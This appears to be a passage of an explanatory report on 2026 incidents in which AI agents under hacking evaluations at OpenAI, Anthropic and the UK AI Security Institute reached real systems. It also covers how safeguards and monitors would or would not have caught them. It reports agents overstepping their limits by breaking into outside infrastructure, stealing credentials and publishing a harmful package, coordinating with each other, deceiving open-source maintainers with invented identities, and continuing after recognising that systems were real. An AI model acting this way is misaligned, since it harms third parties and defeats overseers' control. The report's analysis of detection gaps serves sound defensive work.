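The investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover safeguards, the earlier events in training or OpenAI's response. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. What is known about who saw which alarm therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account, although OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings. Much of the account is embarrassing to OpenAI, which makes it more credible, but it may leave out other signals that employees noticed.

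### Whether OpenAI's normal safeguards would have worked

OpenAI maintains that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It offers several pieces of evidence, some stronger than others.

The weakest evidence concerns the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI found that they would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym. But ExploitGym requires hacking, so the filters would also have flagged an agent that did only what OpenAI had assigned. They might have prevented the incident by stopping the test altogether. That would not show whether they can distinguish an agent that stays within its task from one that leaves it.

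A more informative experiment gave the agents the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it attributes the result to the ChatGPT setup in one place and to Codex, its coding tool, in another. A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough when thousands of agents run at once. If it had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and it took only one agent to start the main message board. The real reduction could have been greater, since many of the 700 joined only because others had.

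OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they take effect, on records from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. This is encouraging because an attack that takes many steps gives the system many chances to catch it. However, OpenAI gives no false-positive rate, and it only recommends auto-review to customers, so not every customer's agents will have it.

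OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved the system after the incident, specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, so success on the same incident is weak evidence of how it would perform in the next one. An alert also helps only if it leads to action. The port-sweep alarm came two weeks before the break-in, and the test continued.

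The normal safeguards would probably have made this attack much less likely. No outside investigator has confirmed that they would have stopped it.

The incident can't show how often customers' agents will behave this way, because the test differed from ordinary use in other ways besides its safeguards. The agents' assigned work was hacking, and some could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. Many tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An invoice-processing agent will rarely face such conditions. The failure to pass on a warning, however, could happen in any company with more than one team.

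### Anthropic's search through old tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to examine its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest of these six runs dated from April, and Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July, so the earliest incident took between 85 and 114 days to identify.

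Anthropic's agents, unlike OpenAI's, didn't have to break out, because a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the internet connection open. Anthropic had told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access. In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the agents took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, an agent published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, an agent scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

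In all four runs against the real company, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and then carried on. A monitor that read those lines as they appeared could have stopped the runs, but Anthropic mostly sampled its test records afterwards. With six affected runs, a 1% sample has about a 6% chance of including at least one. Anthropic would have needed to check about 11% of all the runs for a 50% chance.

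When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three victim organisations, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI, the public registry where the agent had published its package, automatically removed the package after about an hour. This contained the package, but no warning reached Anthropic, which learned of the episode only from its own review.

Anthropic's case is a plainer failure of detection than OpenAI's, because nobody was looking at the right records and so there was no early alarm to misjudge. It is also a different kind of incident, since Anthropic describes no communication between the six runs.

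On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, it also blamed the models' willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow goal and their tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Its analysis was still under way. Operators should expect first explanations of such incidents to be incomplete.

### A warning from outgoing data

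The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. On 28 July its security team detected unusual amounts of data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. The team contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

Agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. According to CyberScoop, they tried to insert harmful code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainers to accept it. Some also left public notes for each other on the coding site GitHub. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* dates the first of these actions to 26 July, so the delay was about two days.

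A monitor that measures outgoing data works even if nobody reads the agent's reasoning, but it will miss harm that involves little data, such as a short deceptive message to a developer. In this case, the unusual transfers led investigators to the deceptive messages, but an agent that sent only the messages might have escaped notice.

The 8% of runs affected isn't comparable with the 0.004% in Anthropic's review, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and, Out-Law News reports, had not told them what they were forbidden to do there. Some of the agents' normal safeguards were also switched off, several days after OpenAI had publicly described what a similar arrangement could lead to.

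### What each organisation changed

OpenAI's most important change is that it now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that the activity was real but saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, confirming it would be a reason to pause.

Whether the rule would have applied that day depends on how OpenAI classifies alerts. The triggers it is drafting include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries, and the June activity involved both. On 19 July, a pause within half an hour of the alarm would have come about two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert, so following the rule would not depend on someone being awake.

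Other changes address the failure to connect warnings. OpenAI is specifying which teams must join a response and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It now requires the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol to be monitored in all training and testing with tools. It has removed the package repository from the environment where these agents ran and tightened network isolation, and it is adding decoys and checks on the volume of outgoing data. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee saying the company is "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

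Hugging Face closed the vulnerabilities the agents had used, replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and put stricter controls on what can run in its clusters. AISI ended its tests and quarantined the environments they had run in.

Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests and made several changes before resuming them, including adding the classifier described earlier, which blocks escape attempts as they happen. Its partners must now verify before every test that the sandbox is closed, and have the model try to escape under close human supervision. They must also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible. OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks strongly support that requirement.

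Anthropic also asks partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that agents have no access. A false claim of this kind gave Anthropic's own agents a reason to treat real companies as part of a simulation. AISI's agents had no stated limits. Clear instructions should help agents that are mistaken about their situation, but they offer less protection against agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, many of which recognised that they had left their task and kept going.
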